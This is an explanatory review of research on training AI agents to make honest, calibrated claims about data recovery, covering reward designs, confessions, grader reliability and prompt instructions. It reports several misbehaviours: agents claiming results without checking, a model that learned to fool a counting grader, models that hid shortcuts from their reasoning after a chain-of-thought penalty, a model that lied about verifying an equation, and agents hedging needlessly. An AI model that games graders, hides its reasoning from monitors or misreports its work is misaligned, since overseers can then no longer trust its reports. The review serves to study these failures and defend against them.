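| Measure | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
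|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six unfamiliar datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six unfamiliar datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the familiar questions, the confidence reward cut this gap from 37 percentage points to 3, though accuracy was about one point lower. Ordinary training made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than it had been before, which fits the argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing.

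An agent with the same training might say that it is 60% sure a backup exists, which is more useful to an operator than a bare "yes", but it still might not check. Under this reward, a well-calibrated guess made with confidence *p* scores *p*² on average, or 0.9025 when the agent is 95% sure. If checking reduces the reward by 0.1, an agent that checks first scores 0.90, slightly less than one that guesses. The operator would then get an honest "95%" from an agent that has checked nothing. The model in the experiment couldn't search for the missing paragraphs, so the study doesn't show whether the reward would encourage checking.

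*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a reward that penalises overconfidence more harshly, giving *q* for a correct answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores about −2.05 at 95% confidence and −3.62 at 99%. The 95% guess now averages only 0.80, so the check is worth running. Like the original confidence reward, this one is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

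*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards tied to several risk tolerances, or limits on a model's error rate. Coverage at a given tolerance usually means the share of questions the model can answer without exceeding that limit. A developer could set a 1% limit for claims that might lead someone to delete a copy and a looser one for suggestions about where to look. The researchers kept the earlier confidence reward but found that removing it made little difference or helped.

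### Rewarding "I don't know"

A grader can also give the agent points for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention substantially reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. Carefully training a model on examples of abstention beforehand could also help it abstain in more of the cases where it should.

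A large reward for abstaining can discourage an agent from looking things up. Suppose a correct claim scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a*, and a check deducts *c* points. If *c* is 0.1, checking and then answering correctly scores 0.9, so if *a* is 0.95 the agent does better by saying "I don't know", even when one call would have found the backup. To avoid this, the developer has to keep *a* below 1 − *c*. Penalising wrong claims and giving 0 for abstaining avoids the problem, because checking then scores higher than abstaining whenever *c* is less than 1.

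Excessive hedging would be a serious fault in an incident, because an operator who hears "unknown" after every deletion will soon stop asking. Instructions can cause this hedging. When Min and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to answer "unknown" if in doubt, it began to do so for questions where the evidence was complete.

A grader could also use the tool log to give credit for "unknown" only if the agent had tried the available checks or had none to try, and to mark the agent down if it had ignored a working backup tool. The grader could require the answer to name whoever might know, such as the provider's support staff. An agent that reports "no snapshots visible to this account, provider not yet asked" abstains on whether the data can be recovered but still tells the operator what to do next.

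### Separate reports graded only for honesty

OpenAI's confession method, introduced in 2025, has the model write a second report after it finishes a task. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a grader rewards this report only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps its reward for the task and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

They argue that an honest confession is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader into passing a fake solution. Trying the trick then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. Lying to the confession grader might also work half the time, but a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns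 more reward on average than lying.

Barak and colleagues tested this by asking a model to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. They deliberately chose a grader model that was bad at counting to grade both the text and the confession. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the text, but its accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

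Grading a confession doesn't require the correct answer to the task, so OpenAI can add confessions to ordinary training instead of building special tests. For recovery claims, a grader could judge whether an agent had checked for backups without a record of whether any existed. It would still need hidden ground truth to catch an agent that ran a sensible check and drew the wrong conclusion.

A confession lists what the task required, whether the answer met each requirement, and any uncertainties. An agent that had announced "all versions destroyed" might list "report only what I have checked" as a requirement and admit that it failed. But if nobody had told it that claims need checks, it might not count the missing check as a failure. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. Operators could reduce this risk by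 adding a field to the report form for the tool result that supports each recovery claim.

Confessions are less reliable for honest mistakes. They also come after the answer, and by then an operator may have deleted a copy of the data. A harness could hold the agent's message until the confession arrives, but this would delay the first warning after a loss.

Training improved confessions mainly when the model had misbehaved. In those cases, it became more likely to say that the misbehaviour had made it fail a requirement, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, of models that deliberately underperform. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say why.

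### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

An accident at Google suggests that penalising an agent for writing "I haven't checked the backups, but I'll say there are none" in its reasoning would backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

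Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used related terms, fell by 61%, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

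If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the admissions would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

Google's comparison with a similar run supports the view that the penalty caused the change. In that run, the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. It is still a single small run, and the shortcuts were ways of gaming a grader, not claims about backups. Applying the result to recovery claims is an inference, but the incentive is the same. If an admission lowers the score and a missing check does not, the agent can raise its score by dropping the admission.

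The penalty for an unsupported claim should therefore depend on the tool log. The agent can't change the log by what it writes, so it can avoid the penalty only by making the tool call that would support the claim or by leaving the claim out. Penalizing an agent for writing "I have not tested this backup" in its final message will reduce such warnings without increasing the number of tests.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Redwood Research warns that such training can make deliberate misconduct look unintentional, and that later models may inherit the habit if developers start their training from the affected ones. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk report.

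These accidents weaken one of the few ways to tell a lie from a mistake, which is to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI could establish that GPT-5.6 Sol's claim to have verified an equation was a lie because the model's reasoning described the equation as unverified. If training had taught the model to omit this from its reasoning, the claim would have looked like confabulation.

### Choosing what the grader judges

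A language-model grader can also be wrong when no one is trying to fool it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two models graded the same runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the known correct answers, but only 0.58 when they sorted the agents' behaviour into categories.

A recovery test can supply known answers by restoring the data. Graders disagree on judgements such as whether an agent misled the operator, but they have little room to disagree when the agent said a table was gone and the test restored it. The harness can also check whether the agent called a backup tool, without relying on a model's judgement.

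To judge whether an agent's reason for withholding a value was true, Sethi and colleagues gave their grading model a description of what the tool could do. Without it, the model would have had to guess whether "I am not able to access account balances" described a real limitation or an invented one. In a small sample, the model's labels matched a person's in 94.4% of the relevant cases. A grader of recovery claims would similarly need a list of the agent's permissions to decide whether "I cannot restore it" was true.

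### Unfamiliar systems

An agent that learns to check backups in training may not do so on an unfamiliar system. The confidence training by Damani and colleagues carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.03 on familiar ones. If an agent were overconfident by 0.21, the claims it made with 95% confidence would be right about 74% of the time. With *L* = 9, those claims would score −1.60 on average, much worse than abstaining.

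How developers begin training can make this worse. In the mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues first trained one version of the model on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects dropped significantly, possibly because it had forgotten some of what it knew.

An agent trained on Railway's old rules might have learned that deletions through the API are final, which stopped being true in May 2026. An agent that had instead learned to read the current documentation and then look for a copy could have coped with the change. Training is more likely to teach this habit of checking if the right answer for the same product varies between tasks.

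Developers could measure how well the habit carries over by testing the agent on hosting companies they kept out of the training. Testing on new databases at familiar companies would not be enough, because the agent would already know where each company lists its backups.

### Training compared with a written instruction

An operator usually can't retrain a commercial model but can add a sentence to its instructions. Sethi and colleagues added one requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded, and this nearly eliminated dishonest answers. Of the 688 answers, 92 improved and one got worse. They chose the wording using half of the subject areas and tested it on the other half, so it was not tailored to the test questions.

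The sentence that worked gave the model a specific way to report failure. Telling the model more firmly to base its answers on the tool's output cut dishonest answers only from 14.10% to 12.06%. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard instructions of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none covered what to do when a tool fails. The rate of dishonest answers was highest, at 24.67%, with CrewAI's instructions, which contained the most forceful demand for a final answer.

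An operator could adapt the idea by requiring the agent to begin any recovery claim with "backup check:" followed by "done", "failed" or "not run". In the original experiment, the model's statement about retrieval was accurate at least 99.7% of the time, and a simple text search could find it. A harness could likewise search for "not run" and hold back any claim marked that way. But an agent that had listed the wrong account's backups could also truthfully write "done", so the instruction would help most when the tool returned something visibly unusable.

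*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark that begins after a tool has failed and tests only whether the agent accurately reports what it did and did not observe. Agents that had to set out their evidence in a fixed structure made far fewer unsupported claims, and most of their replies remained useful. Because every task was blocked by a tool failure, the benchmark could not measure whether this requirement would make agents too cautious when their tools worked.

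A second model can also enforce the requirement. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compares an agent's work with the structured output of its tools and prompts the agent to correct any problems. With the monitor, agents invented fewer results and overcame more tool failures. Running a monitor takes more computation than adding a sentence to the instructions, but it doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistake.

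Instructions to claim only what the evidence supports don't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. An instruction can also disappear when a harness summarises a long session, and the many operators who never expect their agent to delete anything may not think to add one. Training stays with the model wherever people use it, so it still applies in both cases.

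No published study compares instructions with training for recovery claims. The evidence rule that Mao and colleagues tested suppressed false confessions without any training. OpenAI replaced cautious instructions with training in GPT-5.6. Its largest model scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to this change. A fair comparison would test four versions of the same model, with the instruction alone, the training alone, both and neither, on hosting companies that none of them had seen.
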